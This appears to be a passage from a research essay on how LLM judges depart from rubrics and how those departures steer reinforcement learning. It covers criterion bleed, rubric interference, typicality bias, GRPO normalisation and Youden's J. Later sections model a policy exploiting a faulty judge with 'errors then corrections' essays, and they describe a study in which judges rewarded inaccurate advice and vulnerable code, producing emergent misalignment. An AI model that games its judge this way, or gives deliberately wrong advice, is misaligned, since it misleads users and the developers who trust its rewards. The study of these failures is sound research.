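A judge may let one quality of a text affect its score for another. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* with 1,000 summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of tables. They had GPT-4 damage each text in 18 ways, each meant to harm one quality. Some versions had misspelled words or swapped sentences, for example, while others contradicted the source. A judge then scored the original and damaged texts on 11 qualities, one at a time, and the researchers measured how much each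 kind of damage lowered each score.

Misspellings should lower a text's score for grammar but not for coherence, which is about how well the sentences fit together. Yet they lowered GPT-3.5's coherence scores by 1.16 points on a five-point scale, while swapping sentences, which does harm coherence, lowered them by only 0.15. Contradicting the source lowered fluency scores by 2.80 points, compared with 3.68 on the criterion about contradictions. Adding details that the source didn't support had a narrower effect, lowering scores by 2.17 points on the criterion about invented content but by only 0.27 on fluency.

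The wording of the criteria doesn't seem to be the cause. The scores for different qualities still moved together when Hu and colleagues left the criterion blank, and telling the judge to use only the given criterion helped only slightly and unreliably. GPT-4 was worse than GPT-3.5 at ignoring irrelevant damage, especially bad grammar and contradictions. Both models are old, so the size of the effect may be quite different in current judges.

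Bleed could defeat the history teacher's rubric even if the judge scored the unusual criterion perfectly. Suppose her rubric gives 1 to 5 points each for fluency, coherence and containing three errors. A well-written essay with three errors should get 15 points, and an equally well-written accurate essay should get 11 (5 + 5 + 1). If the errors lower fluency by 2.80 and coherence by 2.91, as contradictions did for GPT-3.5, the first essay gets only about 9.3 and ranks below the accurate one. Three wrong facts in a full page would probably lower the scores less than the blatant contradictions in those short texts did. But each ordinary criterion she adds is another score the errors could lower.

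Human graders do this too. Researchers call it the halo effect when a rater's overall impression of an essay colours the scores for its separate traits. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in 12 judges as the correlation between trait scores that remains after allowing for the tendency of good essays to be good in several ways. The average was 0.264, with a range of 0.15 to 0.49, which is about the same as the 0.26 for human raters with a strong halo effect. However, the measure depends heavily on its calibration. The same human raters scored between 0.00 and 0.26 in an analysis of humans alone, and between 0.36 and 0.59 in an analysis that included the judges, so these results don't show that judges are generally worse than people at keeping traits apart.

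### Items judged together

Hu and colleagues asked about one quality at a time. Requesting all the verdicts on a long checklist in one reply is cheaper, but the verdict on one item can then depend on which other items are on the list. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this *rubric interference*. Chen and colleagues cite an argument that it is inherent to checklists, because each new criterion adds more ways for criteria to affect one another.

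On HealthBench, with up to ten rubric items per response, Qwen3-32B gave an item the same verdict alone and in the full list 88.7% of the time. All the verdicts matched for only 36% of responses, since a single changed verdict breaks the match. If changes to ten items were independent, all ten verdicts would match about 30% of the time (0.887¹⁰). Repeated runs of the models gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time, so run-to-run variation explains little of the difference between grading items alone and in a list.

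On scientific questions scored from 0 to 4, the average gap between Qwen3-32B's separate and joint scores grew from 0.20 to 0.36 points as lists grew from two items to eight. This may be partly because the judge's analysis of one item influences its analysis of the next. When the researchers trained Qwen3-14B to match its own separate verdicts, attention from each analysis to the analyses of other items fell by 64%, though they checked this on only ten samples.

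Interference can move scores in either direction. In one example, Qwen3-14B gave an answer 3 for both comprehension and factual support when it judged them separately, but 4 for comprehension and 2 for factual support when it judged them together. So interference differs from default reversion, although it might well affect an inverted item in a list of ordinary ones. The teacher could avoid interference by asking about each item in a separate prompt, but that wouldn't stop criterion bleed, which Hu and colleagues found with only one criterion in the prompt.

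### Familiar text scores well

Another possibility is that judges reward text that resembles what they saw in training. *Perplexity* measures how surprising a text is to a language model. As the model reads, it gives a probability to each token, which is a word or part of a word, based on the text before it. For a text of *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*)

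If every token had a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity would be 10. Predictable text has a lower perplexity.

Murugadoss and colleagues used the perplexity of each response as its grade. They calculated it given only the task, without asking the model to judge anything, and compared it with human ratings. They did the same for scores from a generic prompt, a prompt that named the criterion and a prompt with the full rubric. These are some of the correlations, averaged over models.

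| What people rated | Perplexity | Generic prompt | Criterion name | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.430 | 0.310 | 0.314 | 0.312 |
| Readability | 0.731 | 0.256 | 0.329 | 0.341 |
| Naturalness | 0.274 | 0.454 | 0.458 | 0.466 |
| Insightfulness | 0.266 | 0.327 | 0.444 | 0.339 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.159 | 0.294 | 0.349 | 0.392 |

Perplexity beat all three prompts on readability and fluency but was a poor guide to reasoning. Detailed rubrics helped with reasoning and with the stories that people rated for surprise and other less conventional qualities. They made no difference to fluency, and the full rubric did worse on insightfulness than the criterion's name alone.

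These correlations are with human ratings, so they show that people tend to like text that is predictable to models, but not that judges score text by its predictability. Testing that would require comparing perplexity with the judges' own scores, preferably under a rubric that rewards something unfamiliar. Nik Khah and Bahreini compared judges' choices with the predictability of very short stories and found that assistant training hardly changed the judges' preferences. Their rubric didn't reward strangeness, though, so a judge might still fail to reward it when told to.

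If familiarity does matter, the kind of error in the teacher's essays should matter too. A model trained on text about the French Revolution will assign a low probability to "1798" as the date of the fall of the Bastille, but a much higher one to the famous but unsupported story that Marie Antoinette said "Let them eat cake". Both count as errors under the teacher's rubric, but a judge that penalises improbable text would mark down the essay with the wrong date more. Even a small typicality term in the score would also favour the most conventional essays among those that follow the rubric.

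### Filling gaps in the rubric

Sometimes a judge falls back on its own standard because the rubric doesn't settle the question. Pan and colleagues describe this as silent value completion. Their *Pareto rule* requires a winner to be better in at least one respect and worse in none.

In one of their examples, two responses compare the numbers 66 and 11. Both are correct, but only response A is complete and only response B is concise. If completeness has weight *w* and concision has weight 1 − *w*, A's lead over B is

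*w* − (1 − *w*) = 2*w* − 1

A wins if *w* is more than one half, and B wins if it is less. If the rubric gives no weights, neither it nor the Pareto rule determines a winner, so the judge should answer that the result is undetermined.

The judges that often named winners despite this rule had reasoning switched off. GPT-6.1-sol, a recent and stronger reasoning model, read the actual responses in 200 conflicts, each in both orders. It never named a winner when the prompt gave the Pareto rule. When the prompt didn't say how to handle trade-offs, it named one in 176 of the 400 cases, and in 119 of those it didn't state the assumption behind its choice. The two prompts also asked for different output formats, which may account for some of the difference.

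GPT-6.1-sol did worse on real conversations. Pan and colleagues tested it on 23 pairs of responses where four human raters agreed that each response was better on at least one criterion. With the Pareto rule in the prompt, the model still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments. It applied the rule correctly each time but had scored the individual criteria differently from the human raters, so a clearer rule wouldn't fix the problem.

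None of these results shows that judges fill gaps with *ordinary* standards. In the test with reasoning off, the judges saw only which response was ahead on each criterion, so they had no text to evaluate. When their choices were consistent, they picked the response that was ahead on most criteria. When Ghate and colleagues gave models a user's values and style preferences without ranking them, the models mostly favoured style, and this didn't simply reflect their own taste.

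A judge that picks whichever essay meets the most criteria could still choose the wrong one for the teacher. Suppose her rubric lists "three errors", "fluent" and "well organised" without weights, and the essay with three errors is slightly clumsy and disorganised. An accurate, polished essay would win two criteria to one. If this is the cause, stating that the errors matter most should fix the problem. Filling gaps in the rubric with ordinary standards can't explain a failure on a single, exactly reversed criterion, because such a rubric leaves no gap to fill.

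### Misread negation

People often reverse a criterion by adding "not", and a judge that misses this word will apply the original criterion. Han and Kim found direct evidence that judges misread negation in tests using counselling criteria. Across real conversations and short test cases, six inexpensive models gave contradictory verdicts on the affirmative and negated forms of the same criterion 12.1% of the time in English and 14.1% in Korean. At least one verdict in each contradictory pair must be wrong, although some of these errors will come from ordinary inconsistency between runs.

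One criterion, about ending with a summary, shows the effect of wording more clearly. In 25 combinations of model and test case, the verdict changed between the two Korean forms but not between the two English ones. In 23 of these, the negated Korean form received the opposite verdict from the other three forms. That form forbids finishing without a summary, which is a double negative, so judges may find a plain "not" easier. Five of the 12 criteria accounted for most of the drop in agreement between models on negated Korean criteria, though each had only 12 test cases.

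A judge that misreads negation should have trouble with ordinary criteria such as "does not contain a factual error" as well as with unusual ones. Its mistakes should depend on the rubric's wording rather than on what the rubric rewards. It is not biased toward accurate essays and would sometimes fail one under an ordinary rubric.

The medical reversals by Bagaria and colleagues can't show whether a judge overlooked a negation or applied a fixed idea of a good answer. If Mistral reversed a criterion by adding "not" and Qwen overlooked the word, Qwen would give the same verdict on both versions, as would a judge with a fixed standard.

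### Training against false and harmful text

Developers train assistants to give true answers and avoid harmful ones. This training could make the same models less likely to approve false or harmful text when they act as judges, even if the rubric rewards it. This explanation is plausible, but it is conjecture.

The nearest evidence comes from Murugadoss and colleagues, who found that perplexity correlated with human ratings of harmlessness at 1.000, compared with 0.486 for the generic prompt, 0.749 for the criterion's name and 0.928 for the full rubric. They tentatively suggest that fine-tuning against harmful content lowers the probability the models assign to such text. But a correlation of exactly 1 is suspicious and probably rests on very few responses, since any two data points with different values give a correlation of 1 or −1.

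Even if the figure is sound, it measures how likely the models are to write harmful text, not how they grade it. The low correlation for the generic prompt suggests that the first doesn't always predict the second. The models assigned harmful text a low probability, but they didn't reliably score it lower when prompted only for a quality score.

Some results on unusual tasks count against a strong version of this explanation. GPT-4 nearly always chose the unhelpful response when told to, and the tuned judges for Inverse IFEval appear to have rewarded deliberately wrong answers. GPT-4o's trouble with false answer keys fits the explanation better, but it could also mean that GPT-4o relied more on its own knowledge than on the key. Training might matter more where an error could hurt someone. A judge that accepts a wrong date for the Bastille might still reject a wrong drug dose. If so, the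 medical reversals would be a poor guide to the teacher's essays.

### Telling the causes apart

An experiment could distinguish misread negation from a fixed standard by wording both an ordinary criterion and its reversal in two ways, one with "not" and one without. The judge should give a pass/fail verdict on one criterion at a time, which rules out problems with numbers, interference and gap filling. An essay with no errors would get the following verdicts.

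| Criterion | Faithful judge | Judge that overlooks "not" | Judge that reverts to ordinary standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Every statement in the essay is accurate." | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| "The essay does not contain a factual error." | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| "The essay contains a factual error." | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| "Not every statement in the essay is accurate." | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The third row is the most useful for the teacher because it reverses the ordinary criterion without using "not". If a judge passes the accurate essay there, the reason isn't that it missed a negation.

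The experiment also needs essays with known errors. For these essays, all the verdicts in the table should switch, with one exception. A judge that fails responses in reaction to words like "not" and "error" would still fail these essays on the last three criteria. A judge that can't find the errors will give wrong verdicts on both the ordinary and reversed criteria. Repeating each prompt a few times would show how many of the mistakes are due to inconsistency.

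If the judge reverts to ordinary standards, or fails only when the teacher uses her full rubric, further comparisons can narrow down the reason.

| Possible cause | What to change | What to expect if it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion bleed | Add errors to an essay without changing its style, and ask only about fluency | The fluency score falls |
| Interference | Ask about the errors alone, then within the full checklist | The verdict on the errors changes |
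| Familiar text | Replace strange errors with well-known myths | More of the essays with errors pass |
| Gap filling | State how much each criterion counts | The essays with errors start to win |
| Training against falsehood or harm | Compare a raw model with its trained version, on harmless and dangerous errors | The trained version fails more of the essays with errors, especially dangerous ones |

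More than one of these explanations could apply to the same judge. Familiar myths are also the errors that a judge is most likely to accept as true, so the experimenter should first check that the judge can identify them as false. Otherwise the judge may fail an essay full of myths under the teacher's rubric because it doesn't detect the errors.

The comparison between raw and trained models is the hardest to interpret, because raw models often follow instructions poorly. A raw model that passed essays at random would approve half of the essays with errors, and so might appear to reward errors more readily than its trained version. Researchers would first have to check that the raw model can apply the ordinary criterion.

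## What default reversion predicts for reinforcement learning

In training, the policy receives the judge's score but not the reason for it. A judge might mark an essay down because errors lowered the essay's fluency score, because the judge missed a "not" in the rubric, or because it has a fixed idea of what makes a good history essay. The policy gets the same low score in each case, so we can predict what it will learn from how the scores are wrong, without knowing why.

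The model below shows how a very simple form of default reversion would affect training. It does not come from the literature, and nobody has fitted it to a real judge.

### Two standards in one score

Give each response two scores. The first, *r*, is what it deserves under the rubric, and the second, *d*, is what it would get by the judge's default standard. Suppose the judge reports a weighted average:

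*s* = (1 − λ)*r* + λ*d*

The weight λ is the degree of reversion. At 0 the judge follows the rubric exactly, and at 1 it ignores the rubric.

If the rubric completely reverses the ordinary standard, and both scores are centred on zero, then *d* = −*r* and

*s* = (1 − λ)*r* − λ*r* = (1 − 2λ)*r*

When λ is below 1/2, the responses stay in the right order, but the differences between their scores shrink. At 1/2 they all get the same score, and above 1/2 the order reverses. On a scale from 0 to 1, full inversion means *d* = 1 − *r*. The constant 1 adds λ to every score, which doesn't affect comparisons between responses.

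An idiosyncratic preference behaves differently because *d* has nothing to do with *r*. If the two are uncorrelated and vary equally, the correlation between the judge's scores and the true scores is

(1 − λ) ÷ √((1 − λ)² + λ²)

This is 0.71 when λ is 0.5, 0.24 when λ is 0.8, and zero only when λ is 1. A judge that half ignores "prefer fewer adjectives" still rewards essays with fewer adjectives, along with whatever else it favors. However, the signal is useless if the judge half ignores "contains a factual error".

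The threshold is 1/2 only if default scores and rubric scores vary equally. If default scores vary twice as much, the order reverses at λ = 1/3.

A judge can have a high λ even if it applies the unusual criterion perfectly. In the earlier example of criterion bleed, three planted errors added 4 points to an essay's score on the errors item but took away about 5.7 on fluency and coherence. A λ of 5.7 ÷ (4 + 5.7), or about 0.59, would give the same result.

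### How far the policy moves

Developers often penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point, π₀, so that it doesn't forget how to write while chasing the reward. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(π/π₀) over the policy's own responses. Training then tries to maximise

average score − β × KL divergence

where β sets the strength of the penalty. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another can't help, so *s* − β ln(π/π₀) must be the same for every response. Rearranging gives

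π\*(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) · exp(*s*(*y*)/β)

Each response keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

Suppose a rubric is fully inverted on a 0-to-1 scale, β is 0.1, and the policy starts out writing accurate essays and essays with errors equally often. With a faithful judge, essays with errors become about 22,000 times as common as accurate ones. That ratio falls to 7.4 at a λ of 0.4 and to 1.2 at 0.49. At 0.6, accurate essays are 7.4 times as common as essays with errors. The direction changes at 1/2, but the penalty makes the change gradual instead of sudden. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) derives the same kind of smoothing for judges that make random mistakes.

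### What normalisation cancels

These odds suggest that a judge with a λ of 0.4 is much worse to train on than a faithful one. With a popular training method, that may not be true. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to each prompt and gives each one an *advantage*, which Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, write as

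advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ (group standard deviation + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A response with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and one with a negative advantage becomes less likely.

Suppose a group has two essays with errors and two accurate ones. A faithful judge scores them 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. At a λ of 0.4, the scores are 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4. The standard deviation falls to 0.1, but the advantages stay the same, apart from the effect of ε, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any uniform shrinkage of the scores. At a λ of 0.6, the advantages become −1, −1, +1 and +1.

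The same cancellation can undo a correction to the rewards. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, correct for known error rates by subtracting one constant from every reward and dividing the result by another. Gupta and Joshi point out that this correction has to come after group normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it. A variant called Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so shrunken scores would produce smaller updates there.

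Shrinkage still matters under ordinary GRPO if the scores are noisy, because normalisation enlarges the noise along with the shrunken signal. Suppose a judge's scores vary randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and half the essays in a large group contain errors. With a faithful judge, essays with errors have an average advantage 1.96 higher than accurate ones. The gap falls to 1.41 at a λ of 0.4 and to 0.89 at 0.45.

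Rounding can remove the signal altogether. With a fully inverted rubric on a scale from 1 to 5, a λ of 0.4 turns a deserved 5 into 3.4 and a deserved 1 into 2.6. A judge that reports whole numbers would give both essays a 3. The same happens for any λ between 0.375 and 0.625.

The effect on training also depends on whether the judge blends the standards or switches between them. Suppose a pass/fail judge follows the inverted rubric on a random 60% of responses and reverts completely to the default on the other 40%. It passes 60% of essays with errors and 40% of accurate ones. If half the essays contain errors, its verdicts vary as much as a faithful judge's, so GRPO has no shrinkage to cancel. The policy still learns in the right direction, but the average gap in advantage between essays with errors and accurate ones is 0.4, a fifth of the gap of 2 under a faithful judge.

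### An essay that contains the error and its correction

The history teacher's rubric is only partly inverted, so some essays can do fairly well by both standards. One might date the fall of the Bastille to 1798 and then add, a sentence later, that the correct year is 1789. Her pupils would have less to correct, but an ordinary reader would hardly mind. Suppose the three kinds of essay have these invented scores:

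| Essay | Rubric score *r* | Default score *d* | Judge's score *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0 | 1 | λ |
| Planted errors | 1 | 0 | 1 − λ |
| Planted errors, then corrections | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 + 0.3λ |

The corrected essay beats the one with plain errors when

0.6 + 0.3λ > 1 − λ, so λ > 0.4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 0.31

and beats the accurate essay when

0.6 + 0.3λ > λ, so λ < 0.6 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.86

Between these values, the compromise scores highest. The policy would go wrong long before λ reached 1/2, and it wouldn't go back to writing accurate essays until the judge almost completely ignored the rubric.

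With β at 0.1 and a policy that starts by writing all three kinds equally often, the best shares are as follows.

| λ | Accurate | Planted errors | Errors, then corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 3% | 22% | 75% |
| 0.6 | 14% | 2% | 84% |
| 0.9 | 57% | 0% | 43% |

Without the corrected essays, a λ of 0.4 would leave 88% of essays with plain errors. The judge still prefers essays with plain errors to accurate ones, so a test that compared only these two kinds would make the judge seem safe to train on.

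A third essay can beat the other two in this example at some value of λ only if its *r* and *d* add up to more than 1. The corrected essay's scores add up to 1.5. Under full inversion, every essay's scores add up to exactly 1, because any gain by one standard is an equal loss by the other. Experiments with fully inverted rubrics will therefore miss this kind of drift.

Normalisation does not help here, because the order of the scores has changed. These are the GRPO advantages in a group with one essay of each kind:

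| Essay | Faithful judge | Judge with λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | −1.30 | −1.31 |
| Planted errors | +1.14 | +0.20 |
| Errors, then corrections | +0.16 | +1.11 |

Both judges discourage the accurate essay almost equally. The difference is in which essay gets most of the encouragement.

Most models would not start by writing the three kinds equally often. Suppose 90% of the essays are accurate at first and the other two kinds make up 5% each. Weakening the penalty lets the policy move further from its starting point, roughly as longer training does. At a λ of 0.4, the best shares change like this:

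| Penalty β | Accurate | Planted errors | Errors, then corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 70% | 11% | 19% |
| 0.1 | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| 0.05 | 3% | 8% | 89% |

Essays with plain errors become three times as common, then decline. They score above average at first, when most essays are accurate. Once most essays contain corrected errors, the average score is higher, and essays with plain errors fall below it. A developer who checked the run early would see more planted errors and a rising reward, and could reasonably conclude that training was working.

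The average true score rises from 0.08 to 0.62 over the same range and then settles near 0.6. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls a stall like this a plateau and explains it with a pattern's *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that responses containing the pattern would get from a perfect grader. When a faulty grader rewards a common pattern, training tends to plateau if the conditional advantage is positive and to collapse if it is negative. By the teacher's true scores, a corrected error is better than most of what the policy writes at the start, so its conditional advantage is positive. A compromise that the rubric scored below the starting average would be more likely to cause collapse.

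### Flip rates do not predict the direction

If reversing the rubric never changes a judge's verdict, whether the judge trains the policy backwards depends on which verdict it gives. A judge that fails every response gives the policy no training signal under GRPO, because every response gets an advantage of zero when the whole group has the same score.

In a hypothetical experiment, four judges grade the same essays, some accurate and some with errors. Each judge grades every essay twice, first by the criterion "contains no factual error" and then by "contains a factual error". The policy then trains on the grades from the second criterion.

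| Judge | Flip rate | Signal for errors | Predicted effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows both criteria | 100% | +1 | Writes more errors |
| Passes essays at random, half the time | 50% | 0 | No consistent direction |
| Fails every essay | 0% | 0 | No change |
| Passes accurate essays under both criteria | 0% | −1 | Writes fewer errors |

The last two judges have the same flip rate, but one leaves the policy alone while the other trains it to do the opposite of what the rubric asks. The third column is the *within-prompt signal*, which for pass/fail verdicts is

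pass rate of responses that satisfy the rubric − pass rate of responses that violate it

The HealthBench experiment in which Bagaria and colleagues reversed the response provides the figures to calculate this for an ordinary rubric. Pairs in which Qwen gave both answers the same verdict add equally to both pass rates and cancel out, so the signal is the share of pairs it got right minus the share it got backwards:

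0.377 − 0.178 ≈ 0.20

with a sampling error of about 0.06 either way. So a judge that failed to make the expected distinction in 62% of pairs would still, on average, push a policy in the right direction.

This quantity equals Youden's index, *J*, the rate at which a grader accepts good responses minus the rate at which it accepts bad ones. Rad and colleagues show that if a grader's mistakes are random, GRPO training improves the policy when *J* is positive, makes it worse when *J* is negative, and has no systematic direction when *J* is zero. Their experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise broadly agreed. For an exactly inverted criterion, the judge that switches between standards at random has a *J* of 1 − 2λ, which changes sign at λ = 1/2, the same threshold as in the mixture model.

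Rad and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that halving *J* doubles the training steps needed. By that rule, training with a judge whose *J* is 0.20 would take about five times as many steps as training with a perfect one. This is probably optimistic for a real run, because Gupta and Joshi found that random errors also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or there is a KL penalty.

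The 0.20 signal applies only to ordinary rubrics. Under exactly reversed criteria, the signal would be about +0.20 if Qwen applied them equally well, −0.20 if it graded as before, and zero if it gave everything a failing grade. We can't tell which from the experiment that reversed the rubric, because Qwen's low flip rates there are compatible with either a positive or a negative signal.

The many double fails suggest that learning would be slow. If Qwen's pass rates for Gemma's responses under the two versions, 5.1% and 13.3%, were the same for every prompt, then 66% and 32% of groups of eight responses, respectively, would contain no passes and so provide no gradient. The DAPO method discards such groups, which saves computation but cannot supply the missing gradient.

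### Why one average signal can mislead

A positive signal doesn't guarantee a good result if the judge's mistakes follow a pattern. In the example with corrected errors, the judge scored planted errors above accurate text, but the policy found something the judge scored even higher. Egashira and colleagues make the same objection to relying on *J* or any other average error rate. In one of their arithmetic tests, a grader that accepted a narrow range of wrong answers did more damage than one that accepted a wider range, because the narrow range lay entirely on one side of the correct answer.

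Reversion could easily vary by type of error too. If a judge accepts wrong dates but rejects invented massacres, the policy will learn to write wrong dates. Whether this matters depends on what the teacher wants, but an average over all errors would hide the difference between error types.

The signal can also change as the policy changes. The HealthBench pairs came from Mistral, and another model's answers might be easier or harder for Qwen to tell apart. Gupta and Joshi cite a test outside reinforcement learning in which a grader without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong responses from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. A judge that starts with a small positive signal could lose it as the policy's writing improves, so the measurement needs to use the policy's own responses and continue during training.

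### When the default is familiar text

So far the default standard has been a fixed score. It could also depend on how typical the text is. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a model of this for human preferences:

reward = *r* + α ln π₀(*y*)

Here *r* is the response's true usefulness and π₀ is the probability that a base model gives it. The paper also includes a noise term for each prompt, which doesn't affect comparisons between responses to the same prompt. If α is positive, people prefer the more typical of two equally useful responses.

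Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

π\*(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) · exp((*r* + α ln π₀(*y*))/β)

Since exp((α/β) ln π₀) is the same as π₀^(α/β), this becomes

π\*(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*)^γ · exp(*r*/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

A γ above 1 sharpens the starting distribution. Suppose two errors are equally useful to the teacher, but the policy initially puts the Marie Antoinette cake story in 80% of essays and a wrong date for the Bastille in the other 20%. With no typicality bias, these shares stay the same. If α equals β, γ is 2 and the shares become 94% and 6%, only because the cake story was more common to begin with.

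If the bias is strong enough, it can outweigh the rubric. Suppose accurate essays start out 18 times as common as essays with errors, and the rubric gives the errors 1 and accuracy 0. With β at 0.1, the log of the final odds in favour of errors is

1/β − γ ln 18 = 10 − 2.89γ

When α is 0.2, γ is 3 and essays with errors win by 3.8 to 1. When α is 0.3, γ is 4 and accurate essays win by 4.8 to 1.

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a collection of responses with human ratings. They took 6,874 pairs of responses that had the same rating for correctness and tested whether people found the more typical one more helpful. The estimates were 0.57 ± 0.07 when they measured typicality with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5 Base.

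These values can't go directly into the formula for γ, because the derivation uses the probability of the whole response, while the estimates use the average log-probability per token. For responses of 200 tokens, the exponent would increase by α ÷ 200β, or about 0.03 when α is 0.57 and β is 0.1. The effect could still be considerable, because whole responses differ enormously in probability. If one response's average log-probability is higher than another's by 0.5 per token, the bias multiplies its relative odds by exp(0.57 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1), or about 17. These figures also assume that the rewards and β use comparable scales, which is true of some training runs but not others.

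The estimates describe human raters, so a judge could have a different α. A reward model trained on the human ratings would probably learn the bias, even from unlimited data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also makes this point, but adds that a loss of variety is not inevitable. In its experiments with fine-tuning on examples, which involves no reward, models could end up either less or more varied than their target.

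### Drift that comes from the policy

A policy can avoid unusual text even if its judge is perfect. For any two responses *a* and *b*, the formula for the best policy separates the two influences:

ln(π\*(*a*)/π\*(*b*)) = ln(π₀(*a*)/π₀(*b*)) + (*s*(*a*) − *s*(*b*))/β

The first term on the right comes from the starting policy and the second from the judge. If accurate essays are initially 18 times as common as essays with planted errors, the first term favours accuracy by 2.89. With λ at 0.4 and β at 0.1, the second term favours errors by 2. Accurate essays therefore remain 2.4 times as common after training, even though the judge scores essays with errors higher. Someone who looked only at the trained policy might wrongly blame the judge for this result.

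The formula also assumes that training can find the best policy. But GRPO learns only from responses that the current policy generates, so a faithful judge can't reward a kind of essay that the policy never writes. If 1 essay in 100 has the right kind of error, only 7.7% of groups of eight will include one. If 1 in 1,000 does, only 0.8% will. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, a kind of response that starts with zero probability never appears.

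Assistant models may well start with a narrow range of outputs. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) cites evidence that models trained to follow instructions produce less varied text than their base models. A different prompt might widen the range. In creative writing tests by Zhang and colleagues, asking for several responses with their probabilities increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking for one. They suggest using this method to explore more widely in reinforcement learning. Doing so would give a faithful judge more unusual essays to reward.

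Even when the policy writes the right kind of essay, training can narrow its output to a few variants. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) compares GRPO to drawing coloured balls from an urn and adding more of whichever colours come out. Common solutions appear in more groups, get more reinforcement and become more common still. Rad and colleagues similarly conclude that under GRPO without a KL penalty, the kind of response that starts out most likely eventually dominates other equally good kinds.

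The teacher could therefore end up with hundreds of essays that all repeat the cake story, even if her judge had no preference for familiar myths. A judge with a typicality bias would lead to the same essays, but two comparisons can show which cause was responsible.

| Comparison | If the judge is the cause | If the policy is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Judge scores a fixed set of equally good essays | Familiar errors score higher | Scores are about equal |
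| Policy trains on exact error counts instead of the judge's scores | Variety improves | Essays still repeat the same errors |

Both causes could be present, and exact counts would then restore only some of the variety. The second comparison requires a reliable way to identify the errors without the judge, for example by having a program insert them from a list.

### Predictions that could fail

The model is useful only if experiments could prove it wrong. It makes several predictions that they could test:

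- **Direction should follow the within-prompt signal and not the flip rate.** Take two judges with equally low flip rates under a reversed criterion, one with a positive signal and one with a negative signal. They should train policies in opposite directions. If both policies went the same way, either the mistakes followed a pattern that the average had hidden or the starting policy mattered more. Gupta and Joshi conclude that a model's strong prior tendencies can override the *J* analysis.

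- **Uniform shrinkage should hardly matter under GRPO.** For a fully inverted rubric with precise, repeatable scores, a judge with a λ of 0.3 should train a policy about as well as a faithful one. Removing the division by the standard deviation should make its updates smaller. If the judge trained badly even with the division, λ probably varied between responses.

- **Coarse scores should create a dead zone.** Near a λ of 1/2, whole-number grades should produce many tied groups and little learning, while finer scores from the same judge should still produce some movement. If the finer scores made no difference, the lost detail was mostly noise.

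- **Compromises should appear before ordinary answers return.** With a partly inverted rubric, a moderately reverting judge should encourage errors that come with corrections, warnings or a sceptical narrator. Plain errors should increase at first and then decline. If they kept increasing until nearly all essays had them, either λ was low or the policy never found a good compromise.

- **Familiar errors should gain more under a judge with a typicality bias than under exact scoring.** Both policies should start from the same model and write equally good essays by the rubric. If their errors became equally repetitive, the judge's taste for familiar text would not be needed to explain the repetition.

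- **More unusual samples should help only if the judge rewards them.** Adding essays with planted errors to each group should speed up learning with a faithful judge. With a judge whose signal is negative, they should be marked down, and the policy should move away from errors sooner. If the added essays helped under both judges, the measured signal did not describe how the judges scored those essays.

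## Training runs with inverted or unusual rewards

The mixture model assumes that a policy picks up whatever its judge prefers. *When Rubrics Backfire* (Ding and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this, reporting that shifts in a judge's preferences carry over to models trained on its labels. Training runs in which the judge had to reward something it would normally penalise are harder to find. The closest example is from OpenAI researchers who were studying a different question.

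### Rewarding wrong advice

Training a model to do one narrow thing badly, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Earlier experiments had produced it by having models imitate bad answers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning, which gives the model only a score, could also produce it.

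The researchers trained the ordinary version of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and a "helpful-only" version that OpenAI had trained without safety data. The runs used 6,000 synthetic prompts and covered code and advice on health, law and car maintenance. The judge was o1, also an OpenAI reasoning model. In half of the runs it was instructed to reward inaccurate advice or vulnerable code, and in the other half to reward the opposite. The paper's appendix describes these instructions in one sentence and refers readers to the code release for the full prompts.

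The prompts were ordinary questions from people who wanted help, so this is a reversed criterion rather than an unconventional task. One question from the paper's car-maintenance data asks whether dashboard lights that flicker after the car has been parked overnight are a safety concern. The accurate answer mentions a weak battery or a failing alternator and recommends having the car checked. A subtly wrong answer blames condensation on the gauges. A judge that followed the inverted instructions would score the second answer higher.

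The policies' rewards quickly reached a ceiling when the judge rewarded accuracy. When it rewarded errors, they eventually did too, except in one run.

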